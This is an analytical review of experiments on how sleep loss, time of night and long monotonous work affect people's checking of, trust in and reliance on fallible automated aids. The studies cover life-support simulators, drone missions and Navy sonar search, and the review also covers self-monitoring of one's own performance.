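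The students were only moderately impaired. Their mean reaction time rose by 16 milliseconds, and even the slowest tenth of reactions averaged less than the half-second that usually defines a lapse. But the students took the reaction test before the first block and grew sleepier through the night, so these figures probably understate how tired they were when the aid failed. Even so, one night awake in a laboratory is less taxing than weeks of short sleep on a ship.

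It is also unclear why the students checked more. In 1998, using an earlier version of the simulator, Hockey, Wastell and Sauer had found that people who had missed a night's sleep gathered *less* information while monitoring the system. The Berlin psychologists had expected that sleepy people might save effort in the same way, and they offered two explanations for the opposite result. One is that sleep loss makes people less willing to take risks, as two earlier studies had suggested. But *Examining the Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Decision-Making* describes a study in which people who chronically cut their own sleep short made riskier decisions than normal sleepers. Sleep loss also doesn't make people more thorough in general. In a consumer experiment in *The role of sleep deprivation and fatigue*, sleep-deprived participants relied more on appearance than rested participants did and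 gave an unattractive refrigerator a lower quality rating.

The other explanation is that checking gave the students something to do and helped them stay awake. This fits the quiet control room, where faults came every six or seven minutes and a full check took about 20 seconds. The psychologists noted that, if so, the effect might occur only when the workload is fairly low. An operator who is already busy does not need extra clicks to stay alert and may have no time for them.

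### The same simulator at 5 a.m.

In *Circadian Effects on Simple Components of Complex Task Performance*, a NASA-funded study, Clegg, Wickens and colleagues used the simulator to test the effect of the body clock separately from that of sleep loss. They analysed the results of 49 people who worked on it at either 5 a.m. or 5 p.m. and did not have to stay awake through the night. The aid gave correct diagnoses, then a wrong one, and was unavailable for the final fault. Again, the study did not include an uncertainty display.

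The early-morning group checked oxygen and nitrogen levels more often, particularly in the period before the wrong diagnosis. They also took more steps to confirm that diagnosis than they had for the previous, correct one, while the afternoon group took the same number for both. This difference between the groups fell just short of statistical significance. Its direction matches the Berlin result, which suggests that the time of night alone can make people check more.

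The extra checks did not help them, however. Diagnostic accuracy, measured as the share of repair orders that were correct, was 89% with correct advice, 66% with no aid and 17% with the wrong diagnosis, and time of day made no difference.

Training probably explains much of the difference between the two experiments. The Berlin students had practised for four hours and passed a test. Clegg and colleagues set aside an hour to teach the simulator, two or three days before the session. In the first 2012 experiment, 13 of 14 Berlin-trained students who worked without an aid correctly identified the same fault on which the aid misled others. People with that level of skill can recognise a contradiction when they open the right readings, but someone who cannot interpret the readings gains little from opening more of them, whether tired or rested.

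Clegg and colleagues also found that when the aid disappeared, participants controlled the system about as well at 5 a.m. as at 5 p.m. This suggests that the night-time difficulty in Berlin required both sleep loss and an early hour. The researchers had previously pooled studies of sleep disruption and found that its effects on complex tasks were smaller than on simple reaction tasks, and about three times as large at night as by day.

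Participants did perform worse on one simple task at 5 a.m. In a second simulation, they steered a cursor, managed fuel, answered radio messages and watched for warning lights. They detected 64% of the red lights in the early morning and 85% in the late afternoon, and the gap appeared only when steering was difficult. Both studies used an alarm to announce every fault in the life-support system, so their life-support results concern only errors of commission. Those results do not show that tired people would notice a fault the machine had failed to report, and the missed red lights suggest that they might not.

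### Checking without noticing

Opening a reading helps only if the operator takes in what it shows. In the first 2012 experiment, 11 of the 18 rested students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to refute it. Manzey and colleagues found that students who caught the error spent longer on each reading when the readings contradicted the aid, whereas those who missed it spent no longer than they had when the aid was right.

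The second experiment tested this more directly by stopping the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, and asking what they had seen. Eleven of the 88 students had accepted it. Six of them had not checked it fully. The other five had, but four of those could not correctly report what they had looked at. Three said that the nitrogen flow was at its standard level, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it was much lower. Only one student knew about the contradiction and followed the aid anyway. Manzey and colleagues call the other four students' failure "looking but not seeing". It means that counting clicks does not fully measure verification.

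Sleep loss could well make this failure more common. The 2011 result is somewhat reassuring, because 15 of the 16 students who encountered the error at night noticed it. But their task was slow, and the contradiction was clear to anyone trained to read it.

People also checked less thoroughly when checking took more effort. In the first 2012 experiment, students opened 97.6% of the needed readings when a check required only two. When they also had to adjust the system and watch what happened, they completed 91.1% of the necessary steps, and students with the most automated aid were the most likely to skip the adjustments. Designers can make it easier for tired operators to verify recommendations by putting the two or three decisive readings beside each one.

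### When there is no time or nothing to check

The Berlin students could always take a few extra seconds, but the Patriot crew in Kuwait had about a minute and hardly any independent evidence to consult. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* notes that Navy sonar operators may start their search already tired from collecting the data and still have to finish promptly.

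Manzey and colleagues describe two older experiments on wrong advice in more demanding settings, neither of which varied fatigue. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) gave pilots an aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. When the aid was wrong, the pilots did worse than with no aid, mainly because they followed its advice even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) found a similar loss of accuracy in simulated command decisions, which was greatest when the aid recommended one specific choice.

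The nearest evidence on sleep-deprived people who cannot check a recommendation at all comes from advice given by humans. Häusser, Leder and colleagues (2016), in *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking*, asked 96 students to estimate the flight distances between European cities. About half had been awake for 24 hours. After each estimate, the students saw a figure from one of two advisers and could revise their own. They had no map or other source to consult, but they were told that one adviser had ranked 7th out of 100 people on the same task and the other 52nd. The better adviser's figures were off by 16% on average, and the weaker one's by 55%.

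Sleep-deprived students moved 43% of the way from their own estimate towards the advice, compared with 34% for rested students. Most of the increase was for the weaker adviser, towards whose advice tired students moved 34% of the way and rested students 22%. For the better adviser the figures were 53% and 47%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So tired students distinguished less between a good source and a mediocre one.

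The tired students' greater acceptance of advice did not necessarily make their answers worse. Their own first estimates were off by about 52%, compared with 46% for rested students, so they had slightly more reason to seek help. Häusser and colleagues found that they also gained more accuracy from the better adviser than rested students did. Even the weaker adviser improved the estimates a little on average, because an estimate that is too high and one that is too low partly cancel out when combined. An operator who must either fire or hold fire cannot average the two. The students could also see the advisers' ranks, which indicated their reliability, throughout the task. Even so, the tired students gave advice from an adviser ranked 52nd out of 100 about one and a half times as much weight as the rested students did.

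## Two-hour drone missions with a reliable or an unreliable aid

An experiment at the University of Central Florida tested whether people still respond to an aid's reliability after two hours of monotonous work. Wohleber, Calhoun and colleagues reported the first results in *The Impact Of Automation Reliability And Operator Fatigue On Performance And Reliance* (2016). The 131 participants were psychology students. The researchers did not keep them awake beforehand, and the aid did not show how likely any recommendation was to be wrong.

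The fatigue in this experiment came from the work itself, which Gerald Matthews, a psychologist on the team, distinguishes from the effects of sleep loss and the body clock. In *Accounting for Fatigue in Systems Design and Operations*, he describes a driving-simulator experiment in which one group had full automation, another had to steer against gusts of wind and a third drove normally. When a van pulled out at the end of the drive, the group with full automation was the slowest to brake and steer. An aid that leaves the operator little to do can therefore cause some of the fatigue that makes its errors dangerous.

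### The mission

After about an hour of training, each student supervised four simulated drones for two hours. About two tasks arrived each minute, because the researchers wanted to bore the students without overloading them. Two surveillance tasks came with recommendations, which the student had to accept or replace before time ran out.

In the easier task, students counted the green diamonds among 19 to 26 green symbols on a map, and the aid highlighted one of eight possible answers. In the harder one, the aid marked some of the tanks in a photograph as enemy targets and recommended whether to authorise a strike. Friendly and enemy tanks differed only slightly in proportions and gun barrel length. Each task came up 60 times during the mission.

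The aid was right 86.7% of the time for 67 of the students and 60% of the time for the other 64. Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose a poor lower figure, citing earlier research that found aids less than about 70–75% reliable can leave people worse off than having no aid. Participants in pilot tests noticed the difference.

### Accuracy and reliance over time

As intended, the students' task engagement (a questionnaire measure of energy, motivation and concentration) fell over the two hours, by about 1.3 standard deviations. They rated the workload at only about 36 out of 100, and those with the unreliable aid found the work more demanding. Wohleber and colleagues also found that students trusted the reliable aid more.

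The researchers measured reliance as the share of recommendations that students accepted. Reliance fell over time in both groups, but less with the reliable aid, so the gap between the groups widened as the students tired. When the researchers analysed the two tasks separately, this pattern was clear only in the tank task.

| | Aid right 86.7% of the time | Aid right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
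| Accuracy, tanks | Below its starting level from 60 to 90 minutes, then recovered | Below its starting level from 45 to 105 minutes, then recovered |
| Accuracy, counting | Back at its starting level in the second hour | Slightly below its starting level for parts of the second hour |
| Reliance, tanks | Fell | Fell further and less evenly |
| Reliance, counting | Fairly steady | Uneven, with no clear trend |

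The results contradict the idea that tired people save effort by accepting whatever the machine proposes. Accepting every recommendation would have been the easiest way to deal with the tanks, but students accepted more tank recommendations than the aid's reliability justified at first, and fewer than it justified by the end. The team's explanation is that students treated assessing the aid's advice as an extra task and dropped it when they tired. That would also save effort, but it would lead them to underuse the aid (disuse) rather than rely on it too much (misuse).

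Other results make it less certain that fatigue caused the fall in reliance. How engaged students felt was unrelated to how often they accepted recommendations in the second hour. Matthews describes an earlier 60-minute experiment with 101 students on the same simulator, in which engagement was also unrelated to reliance under high workload. In both experiments, less engaged students more often let surveillance images expire unopened, although in the two-hour mission this link held only for the counting task. Fatigue may therefore have more effect on whether people look at a recommendation than on whether they accept it.

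Motivation also affected performance. Accuracy on the tanks recovered in the last 15 minutes, when students could see on the map that the drones were nearing the end of their routes. If the earlier decline had come only from exhausted capacity, the students could not have recovered so quickly without a rest.

The students also gained experience with the aid as they grew more tired, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of experience from those of fatigue. A group that saw the same number of recommendations but took breaks might have shown the same widening gap, because it too would have learned which aid to avoid. Two hours of dull work did not, however, stop the students from treating a good aid and a poor one differently.

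### Knowing that an aid is poor without knowing when it is wrong

A difference in acceptance rates does not prove that people know how reliable their aid is. A student who ignores the aid might judge 80% of the tank photographs correctly. If the student's errors are independent of the aid's, the student will agree with the 86.7% aid on 72% of trials and with the 60% aid on 56%, a gap of 16 percentage points.

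The widening gap is better evidence, because an equal loss of skill in both groups would have narrowed it. If the students' own accuracy had dropped to 70%, for example, the match would have fallen to 65% with the better aid and 54% with the poorer one, shrinking the gap to 11 points. Students with the poorer aid were therefore probably turning away from it.

That did not necessarily help them to catch its errors. In a task with two possible answers, such as the strike decision, accuracy and the acceptance rate are related as follows:

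accuracy + acceptance rate = 2 × reliability × hit rate + (1 − reliability)

Accuracy counts correct recommendations that the student accepted (hits) and incorrect ones that the student rejected. The acceptance rate counts all accepted recommendations, correct or incorrect. Their sum therefore includes each hit twice and each incorrect recommendation once. If reliability stays the same and both accuracy and acceptance fall, the hit rate must have fallen.

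With the poor aid, acceptance and accuracy both fell for much of the second hour, so students were very probably rejecting more correct recommendations. This is not certain, because the aid's reliability varied slightly between 15-minute blocks. Students also caught more of the aid's errors only if acceptance fell further than accuracy. The team did not report hits and false alarms separately, so the experiment does not show how fatigue affected discrimination.

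An operator can match their acceptance rate to an aid's reliability and still be unable to tell its correct recommendations from its wrong ones. If an operator knows that an aid is right 60% of the time and so rejects 40% of its recommendations at random, they will be right in 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of cases, which is worse than the 60% they would get by accepting everything. An operator can use overall reliability to judge how much checking is worthwhile, but needs evidence about the individual case to decide which recommendations to reject.

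*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* found a similar separation in an experiment on the reliability and transparency of advice, not on fatigue. People trusted a highly reliable aid more, decided faster with it and accepted more of its correct advice than they did with a less reliable aid, but they rejected about the same share of incorrect advice from both.

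### Army drone operators after a full working day

The US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory ran a similar test with 22 soldiers who were qualified drone operators and had about six years' experience on average (Wilson, Long and colleagues, 2021, *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*). The soldiers flew a 60-minute mission in the Army's simulator, searching for an important target in a crowded civilian area. They also tried out a hypothetical target identification system, which gave an alert and a location when it detected an enemy armoured personnel carrier. They had to look for the vehicle and report whether it was there before the alert disappeared.

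The system was 90% accurate for half of the operators and 70% accurate for the other half, and all of its errors were false alarms about vehicles. It did not indicate which alerts were doubtful.

Before a later study of fatigue, the laboratory needed a reliable way to raise or lower operators' trust. The researchers expected the two accuracy levels to change trust by about one standard deviation, but the difference was less than 0.2, and neither trust questionnaire showed a statistically significant gap. Operators with the more accurate system did agree more strongly that, when uncertain, they would believe the system over themselves. A difference on one item is weak evidence when the full questionnaires show no significant difference.

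The system's accuracy appeared to affect trust more when operators were more tired. Operators rated how fatigued, sluggish and worn out they felt, and the researchers sorted them into three levels of fatigue. Those with the more accurate system trusted it more, by 0.41 points among the least tired, 1.38 among the moderately tired and 5.02 among the most tired. Wilson and colleagues concluded that tired operators paid more attention to a system's accuracy when deciding how far to trust it. They saw this as consistent with the Florida results and with the closer checking by sleep-deprived students in Berlin.

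Twenty-two people are too few to establish that. Two accuracy levels and three fatigue levels make six groups, with fewer than four people in each on average, so one or two unusual operators could have produced the largest gap. The published cut-offs put scores of 1 to 2 in the middle level and 3 to 4 in the highest, so scores between 2 and 3 fall in neither. The researchers did not assign anyone to be tired or rested. Most operators arrived at about 6 p.m., after a duty day that had begun with physical training at about 5.30 a.m. The laboratory tried to recruit some of them for their one free day a week, but nobody was willing. The study therefore compares soldiers who felt more and less worn out after similar days. They rated their fatigue after the mission, when their experience with the system could have influenced how tired they felt.

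The sample is also too small to show that accuracy had no effect on trust. The researchers had planned for 34 people, but the pandemic interrupted recruitment. With 11 people per group, the observed difference was about 0.1 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.7 to 0.9. The data are therefore compatible with an effect almost as large as the one the study was planned to detect, or with a moderate effect in the opposite direction. Detecting a true difference of 0.2 standard deviations with the usual 80% probability would take nearly 800 people.

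The study's results are also about trust and do not include how often operators correctly confirmed or dismissed an alert. A later experiment from the same laboratory suggests that trust is a poor substitute for such figures. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, gave 17 Army aviators four simulated flying tasks to manage at once, with automation they could switch on for any task. The automation was 70% reliable in two trials and 90% reliable in the other two. The aviators used it about equally at both levels, and their trust ratings did not predict how much they used it. The experiment did not vary fatigue. Each trial lasted only about five minutes, which may be too short for even experienced people to notice a difference of 20 percentage points while handling four tasks.

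### Changing reliability without induced fatigue

Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, tested whether people track changes in an aid's reliability. They did not try to tire anyone, so their results serve as a comparison for the Florida experiment. They recruited 139 people online and analysed data from the 80 whose first answers were accurate enough to suggest they were paying attention.

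Participants decided whether an image contained more blue or more orange squares, with the colours split 51 to 49. They gave a first answer, saw the aid's recommendation and then gave a final answer. The aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% over six blocks of 50 trials for one group, and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. Participants knew the aid made mistakes, but nothing on the screen showed its current reliability.

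Holland and colleagues measured how often people switched their answer, using only the trials on which their first answer differed from the recommendation. This avoids the problem of chance agreement in the Florida measure. Switching tended to rise in the group whose aid improved and to fall in the group whose aid got worse. The difference between the two trends was statistically significant, although neither trend was significant on its own. Trust did not differ between the groups at any stage or change over time in either group.

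The changes in switching were small. Based on the estimated slopes, switching rose by about 10 percentage points in one group and fell by about 15 in the other, while reliability changed by 50. Switching could change this much even if people learned nothing about the aid's overall reliability, because when an aid improves, the person is wrong in a larger share of its disagreements with them, and people are somewhat more willing to switch when they are wrong.

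Suppose a person's first answers are right 70% of the time and their errors are independent of the aid's. When they disagree, the aid is right 30% of the time if its reliability is 50%, and always right if its reliability is 100%. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, people switched to correct advice in 34% of disagreements and to incorrect advice in 20%. If those rates stayed fixed, people would switch in about 24% of disagreements with the 50% reliable aid and 34% with the 100% reliable one, which is close to what Holland and colleagues found. This could explain why behaviour followed reliability while trust stayed the same, so Holland and colleagues' study is not firm evidence that people had learned how good the aid was.

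Experiments that ask people to estimate an aid's reliability show that they learn it slowly and imperfectly. In *Human Behavioral Response to Fluctuating Automation Reliability* (Hutchinson, Farrell and colleagues, 2021), participants classified ships with an aid whose reliability changed during the task. Those who had worked with the aid at low reliability gave lower estimates later, when its reliability was high. In a related experiment by Hutchinson and colleagues, an aid began at either 90% or 60% reliability and then switched to 75%. Participants underestimated its reliability at first, and after the switch their estimates moved towards 75% but did not reach it. Their estimates also fell immediately after each wrong recommendation.

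Neither experiment tested fatigue, but both are relevant to equipment that fails and recovers, as the radio network on the Gettysburg did. An operator who has just worked through a period of bad recommendations may keep rejecting correct ones after the fault is repaired. After a long run of correct recommendations, an operator may instead accept the first errors from a new fault, having not yet seen enough of them to notice the change.

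## Navy sonar operators through 24 hours awake

At the US Naval Health Research Center in San Diego, trained operators stayed awake for just over 24 hours and searched sonar images for threats with the help of an aid that made mistakes. Max Kailler Smith and three colleagues reported the results in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (2025). Their experiment resembled a real watch more closely than the Berlin and Florida experiments, because the participants had trained for the task as part of their jobs and the aid imitated equipment already in service. The experiment tested fatigue from sleep loss and time of night. It did not test an uncertainty display, because the aid never showed a confidence level for its cues.

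### The search task and the four sessions

Unmanned vehicles record sonar images of the sea floor, and operators scroll through them looking for threats. Real threats are so rare that an operator may inspect a whole data set without encountering one. Smith and colleagues built their simulation from recordings of practice missions and inserted three types of artificial target, whose appearance is secret.

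Before each session, the operators learned which of the three types was the primary target. Each data set contained five objects of that type and five of the other two. An operator who saw a possible target drew a box around it, chose its type from a menu and rated their confidence from 1 (little or none) to 5 (maximal). The aid drew a dashed circle around anything it classified as a primary target. The operator clicked the circle to accept or reject it, then boxed and rated the object as usual. The aid missed some targets and circled some objects that were not targets, at the same rates in every session.

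Forty-one people on active duty took part. The researchers excluded five because they could not confirm that all five had stayed awake, leaving 36. The operators arrived at 6.30 a.m. and worked four sessions of up to three hours, starting at 7 a.m., 6 p.m., about 12.30 a.m. and 7 a.m. the next day. They could leave between the first two sessions but wore a wrist monitor to detect naps. They then stayed in the laboratory overnight. They had to avoid caffeine, nicotine and alcohol throughout.

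Each operator completed four sessions, three with the aid and one without. The session without the aid came first for half the operators and second for the other half. The early session with the aid served as the rested baseline.

By the last session, the operators' average rating on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale had risen from about 4 to 8.1, where 8 means sleepy and making some effort to stay alert. Their alertness score, which a mathematical model calculated from their sleep history, had fallen from over 80 to 58. A score below 70 counts as impaired in that model.

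### Accepting and rejecting cues

| | Rested | After midnight | 7 a.m. the next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid cues accepted (misuse) | 26.8% | 21.2% | 23.1% |
| Valid cues rejected (disuse) | 21.7% | 17.4% | 19.4% |
| d′ for cues, calculated from the two rows above | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Primary targets found | 79% | 81% | 78% |
| Time to finish the search | 103 min | 84 min | 73 min |
| Metacognitive sensitivity (0.5 is chance) | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
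| Confidence in false alarms, from 1 to 5 | 2.11 | 2.19 | 2.46 |
| Trust in the aid, from 1 to 7 | 3.40 | 3.20 | 2.91 |

The operators were no worse at telling valid cues from invalid ones after a night awake. When rested, they accepted 78.3% of valid cues and 26.8% of invalid ones, for a d′ of 0.78 + 0.62 = 1.40. In the last session, they accepted 80.6% of valid cues and 23.1% of invalid ones, for a d′ of 0.86 + 0.74 = 1.60. Response bias was close to zero both times, with c at −0.08 and −0.06.

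These d′ values are rough because they come from group averages. No session had more than five valid cues, so rejecting a single one changed an operator's rate by at least 20 percentage points. Variation between operators on valid cues alone gives each d′ a standard error of about 0.15, so the rise from 1.4 to 1.6 could easily be chance.

Smith and colleagues analysed their data with Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a change with how well they fit no change. For valid cues, the data were about ten times as likely if the rejection rate had stayed the same. For invalid cues, the average moved towards fewer mistakes, but the Bayes factor was 1.01, which favours neither possibility. Smith and colleagues concluded that misuse did not differ between sessions, but that result is better described as inconclusive.

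Whether the operators did better than someone who accepted every cue depends on the aid's reliability, which is secret. If a share r of the cues is valid, a rested operator with the average rates handles 0.783r + 0.732(1 − r) of them correctly, while someone who accepts every cue handles r correctly. The operator therefore does better if fewer than about 77% of the cues are valid. With the rates from the last session, that threshold is about 80%. Both figures give equal weight to missed threats and false alarms, which the Navy presumably does not.

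The aid did not measurably help rested operators. They found 79.4% of the primary targets with it and 78.7% without it. They took an average of 103 minutes with the aid and 89 without it, although the evidence for that difference was weak.

### How well confidence separated targets from false alarms

In real missions, the operators' confidence ratings influence which forces the Navy sends to confirm or neutralise a possible threat. Mistakenly marking a rock as a threat does little harm if the operator gives it a low rating, because checking it can wait, but a high rating can lead the Navy to send a vehicle or crew to the wrong place.

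Researchers measure how informative such ratings are by applying signal detection theory a second time. The operator's first decision (type 1) is whether the object is a target. The confidence rating is a second judgement (type 2), about whether the first decision was right. *Metacognitive sensitivity and symptoms of mental disorder* defines a type-2 hit as high confidence in a correct decision and a type-2 false alarm as high confidence in an incorrect one.

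The five-point scale can be divided into high and low confidence at different cutoffs, so the calculation uses every possible one. For each cutoff, researchers plot the share of correct decisions rated at or above it against the same share for incorrect decisions. The points form a curve called the type-2 receiver operating characteristic (ROC). Smith and colleagues measured metacognitive sensitivity as the area under this curve, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct decision has a higher rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one, counting ties as half. An area of 0.5 means that confidence gives no information about whether a decision is correct, and an area of 1 means that every correct decision has a higher rating than every incorrect one.

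The invented ratings below show how the area responds to two different changes in an operator's behaviour.

| Confidence | Correct marks | Wrong marks | Wrong marks made more confidently | Wrong marks without the three least confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Average confidence | 3.6 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
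| Area, compared with the correct marks | – | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

With the line at 4, 60% of the correct marks and 10% of the wrong ones in the third column count as confident. With the line at 3, the shares are 80% and 30%. If the operator becomes surer of some wrong marks, as in the fourth column, the share of wrong marks that count as confident rises to 20% with the line at 4 and 50% with the line at 3, and the area shrinks.

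In the Navy experiment, the area fell from 0.75 when the operators were rested to 0.70 in the last session. Average confidence in correctly identified targets stayed at about 3.6 out of 5, while confidence in false alarms rose from 2.11 to 2.46. The ratings were still useful, since correctly identified targets scored more than a point higher on average than false alarms. The evidence for both changes was moderate on the researchers' scale, with Bayes factors of 5.0 for the area and 3.2 for confidence in false alarms.

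A heavier mental load can have a similar effect on people who are not tired. *Manipulation of working memory contents selectively impairs metacognitive sensitivity* describes two experiments in which people made visual judgements while holding other material in mind. When the memory task was hard, they became less confident in their correct answers and more confident in their wrong ones. Smith and colleagues suggest that sleep loss impairs the prefrontal brain functions people use to monitor themselves but leaves visual search largely intact. This is a conjecture, because they did not record brain activity.

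Trust in the aid fell too, from 3.40 to 2.91 on a seven-point scale. The operators completed a trust questionnaire after every session with the aid, and the score averages six items, such as whether the aid was dependable and reliable. Their answers to the distrust items, such as whether the aid was deceptive, did not change. Although they trusted the aid less, they kept accepting valid cues at about the same rate.

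### Practice, habits of marking and the missing comparison

As in the Florida experiment, fatigue and practice increased together, because every operator's two night sessions were also their third and fourth. Practice probably explains part of the drop in search time from 103 to 73 minutes, and wanting to finish may explain some of the rest. Practice may also have hidden a loss of skill from fatigue, since the two effects could have cancelled out and left d′ unchanged.

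The baseline figures are a reason to doubt that fatigue caused the fall in metacognitive sensitivity. Half of the operators first used the aid at 7 a.m., in their first session, and the others at 6 p.m., in their second. Both groups were rested, with average sleepiness ratings of 4.0 and 4.1. The area was 0.78 for the morning group and 0.71 for the evening group, and it was also 0.71 for all operators together after midnight. If 0.71 is normal for a rested person in a second session, fatigue explains almost none of the fall.

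That comparison is weak on its own, because it is between two small groups of different people and the Bayes factor was only 1.7. The operators who worked without the aid in those sessions showed no such gap, with areas of 0.73 in the morning and 0.75 in the evening. However, acceptance of invalid cues followed the same pattern as the area. The morning group accepted 30.9% of them and the evening group 22.7%, and the rate stayed close to the lower figure all night. The operators seem to have been getting used to the aid during their first few hours of work.

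Smith and colleagues argue that repeated use of the aid was not the cause of the falls in metacognitive sensitivity and trust, because the operators' ratings of their familiarity with the aid did not change. But a feeling of familiarity is a poor measure of practice. Each session also exposed the operators to more of the aid's false cues, which could have lowered their trust even if they had slept.

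A change in what the operators chose to mark could also have reduced the area. A rested operator with plenty of time may mark doubtful objects and rate them 1, while a tired operator in a hurry may skip them. In the last column of the invented table, removing the three least confident wrong marks raises average confidence in the remaining wrong marks from 2.1 to 2.6 and lowers the area from 0.81 to 0.75, although the operator's insight into any given object has not changed. The Navy data fit this account fairly well, because the operators searched faster at night and their false-alarm rate fell from 82% to 73%. Checking it would require a count of marks at each confidence level, but the paper gives only averages.

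Those false-alarm rates of about three-quarters overstate how often operators marked harmless objects on the sea floor. The researchers divided the number of false alarms by the number of false alarms plus correct rejections. To score a correct rejection, an operator had to label a non-primary target correctly or reject an invalid cue. The rocks and debris that an operator rightly passed over did not count. The paper's overall measure of detection, A′, uses the same rate, so its values of about 0.6, where 0.5 is chance, understate how well the operators detected targets. The misuse figures are unaffected because they are shares of the invalid cues that the operators saw.

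The rates imply that false alarms far outnumbered real finds. If an operator made eight correct rejections in each session, a false-alarm rate of 82% when rested would mean about 37 false alarms, and a rate of 73% when tired would mean about 21, compared with roughly four primary targets found. If 30% of the rested operator's false alarms and 50% of the tired operator's were rated 3 or higher, as in the invented table, each session would have about 11 such false alarms. The Navy therefore might not send more vehicles to harmless objects after operators had gone a night without sleep, even if false alarms had higher ratings on average.

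The area also measures less than the term "metacognitive sensitivity" suggests. Smith and colleagues calculated it only from hits and false alarms. Operators gave no rating when they overlooked a target, so the area does not show whether tired operators suspected they had missed something. It also combines objects that operators found themselves with objects the aid had circled, so it does not show whether operators knew which of the aid's cues they had been wrong to accept.

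None of the operators worked without the aid at night, because they were available only for a short training period, so the experiment cannot show whether the aid protected them from the effects of fatigue. An earlier study by the same laboratory, led by Timothy Dunn, suggests they did not need protecting. Operators in that study did the same search without an aid through a similar period awake, and they kept up their performance and got faster. Smith and colleagues attribute the steady results in both studies to expertise and practice. A group that did all four sessions after normal sleep would show how much practice contributes.

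### Judging a whole task after sleep loss

Most research on self-confidence after sleep loss has tested students or other volunteers working without a decision aid. In some experiments, participants rate how well they did on a whole task, and in others they rate how sure they are of each answer. Operators who know that their work is getting worse can ask for relief, but they need confidence that varies from case to case to decide which recommendation to check again.

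*The Effect of Sleep Loss on Retrospective Metacognitive Judgements* (Sundelin, Jemstedt and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, which randomly assigned 182 healthy adults to a night without sleep or a normal night. The next day, everyone took five short smartphone tests three times each, covering attention, arithmetic, memory and control of attention. After each test, they rated their performance from 1 to 9.

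The sleep-deprived group performed somewhat worse and rated themselves lower. Only 51% of their ratings were at or above the overall median, compared with 68% in the rested group. But individual ratings were almost useless for telling whether someone had performed above or below the median. Sundelin and colleagues found that sleep-deprived people placed themselves on the correct side of the median 55% of the time and rested people 59%, when guessing would give about 50%.

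The probability that sleep loss reduced this accuracy by at least 10 percentage points was under 1%. The probability of a reduction of at least 5 points was 21%, so a small effect remains possible. The tired group also had little room to do worse, because the rested group was already close to guessing. The tests were new to most participants, and people may have based their ratings on how hard a test felt or on a general belief that a sleepless night lowers performance. That belief would lower the whole group's ratings without helping anyone recognise their own bad session.

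Tired people can also be too pessimistic about their performance. In *The ability to self-monitor cognitive performance during 60 h total sleep deprivation* (Boardman, Bei and colleagues, 2018), 40 adults stayed awake for 66 hours and took tests of reaction time and of arithmetic at three levels of difficulty. While sleep-deprived, they judged their reaction times accurately but thought they had done worse in arithmetic than they had, especially on harder problems. Sundelin and colleagues describe a similar result for nurses on a night shift, who were more pessimistic about their reaction times although their performance showed no major impairment.

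*The impact of sleep loss on performance monitoring and error-monitoring* (Boardman, Porcheret and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 28 experiments and found that sleep loss had no consistent effect on how accurately people judge their own performance. Seven studies reported a change in this accuracy, on 14 tasks in all. People underestimated themselves more on six of the tasks, overestimated themselves more on five, and judged themselves more accurately on three. A tired crew member's judgement of how well the watch is going is therefore weak evidence, like a sleepiness rating.

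### Confidence in each answer

When people rate every answer, laboratory results are more favourable than the Navy's. In *On the ability to self-monitor cognitive performance during sleep-deprivation*, people added rapidly presented numbers and rated their certainty in each sum. Their addition got worse as they went without sleep and recovered after they slept, but their calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right, did not change. Neither did their resolution, the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers, which the Navy's measure is meant to capture.

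The psychologist J. V. Baranski obtained a similar result in 2007. According to the review by Boardman and colleagues, people were well calibrated when they compared images or added numbers, but overconfident about general knowledge. Sleep loss did not change this.

Evidence of impairment comes mainly from studies that correlate confidence with accuracy. Aidman, Jackson and Kleitman (2018, *Effects of sleep deprivation on executive functioning, cognitive abilities, metacognitive confidence*) kept 13 men from the Australian Army awake for 40 hours and gave them a medical diagnosis test with confidence ratings. The review reports that confidence and accuracy correlated strongly when the men were rested and less strongly when they were sleep-deprived. An earlier study by Mark Blagrove and Lucy Akehurst found the same. In both studies, the correlation was weaker only in some test sessions, with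 no evident pattern.

Thirteen people are too few to measure a change in a correlation. If the correlation was calculated across the 13 men, an observed value of 0.7 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.24 to 0.90, so it could drop sharply between sessions by chance. A correlation also depends on how much people vary, so if nearly everyone is unsure of everything late at night, it shrinks even when their remaining confidence is well placed.

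Three other studies in the review match the Navy finding more closely. In two of them, one on total sleep deprivation and the other on a series of short nights, people made more false alarms and were more often highly confident in wrong answers. In the third, people who had slept too little recognised their correct answers as well as before but more often mistook errors for correct answers. Smith and colleagues likewise found no change in confidence about real targets and more confidence about false ones.

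Recordings of brain activity offer indirect support. When a person makes a mistake, electrodes on the scalp pick up two responses. The first comes within about a tenth of a second, whether or not the person notices the error. The second comes later and is larger when the person notices. In the studies that Boardman and colleagues reviewed, sleep loss weakened the first response in six of ten and the second in five of nine. But none of those studies asked people to report each error as they noticed it.

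In later research, Johanna Boardman (2022) found that people noticed fewer of their errors after restricted sleep but not after a night with no sleep. The difference may come from the samples, since 27 people took the test after short nights and only 14 after total deprivation. If the difference is real, it matters for ships, where crews are more likely to be short of sleep for weeks than to stay awake for 24 hours. The Navy experiment would then have tested the kind of sleep loss that does less harm to people's ability to notice their errors.

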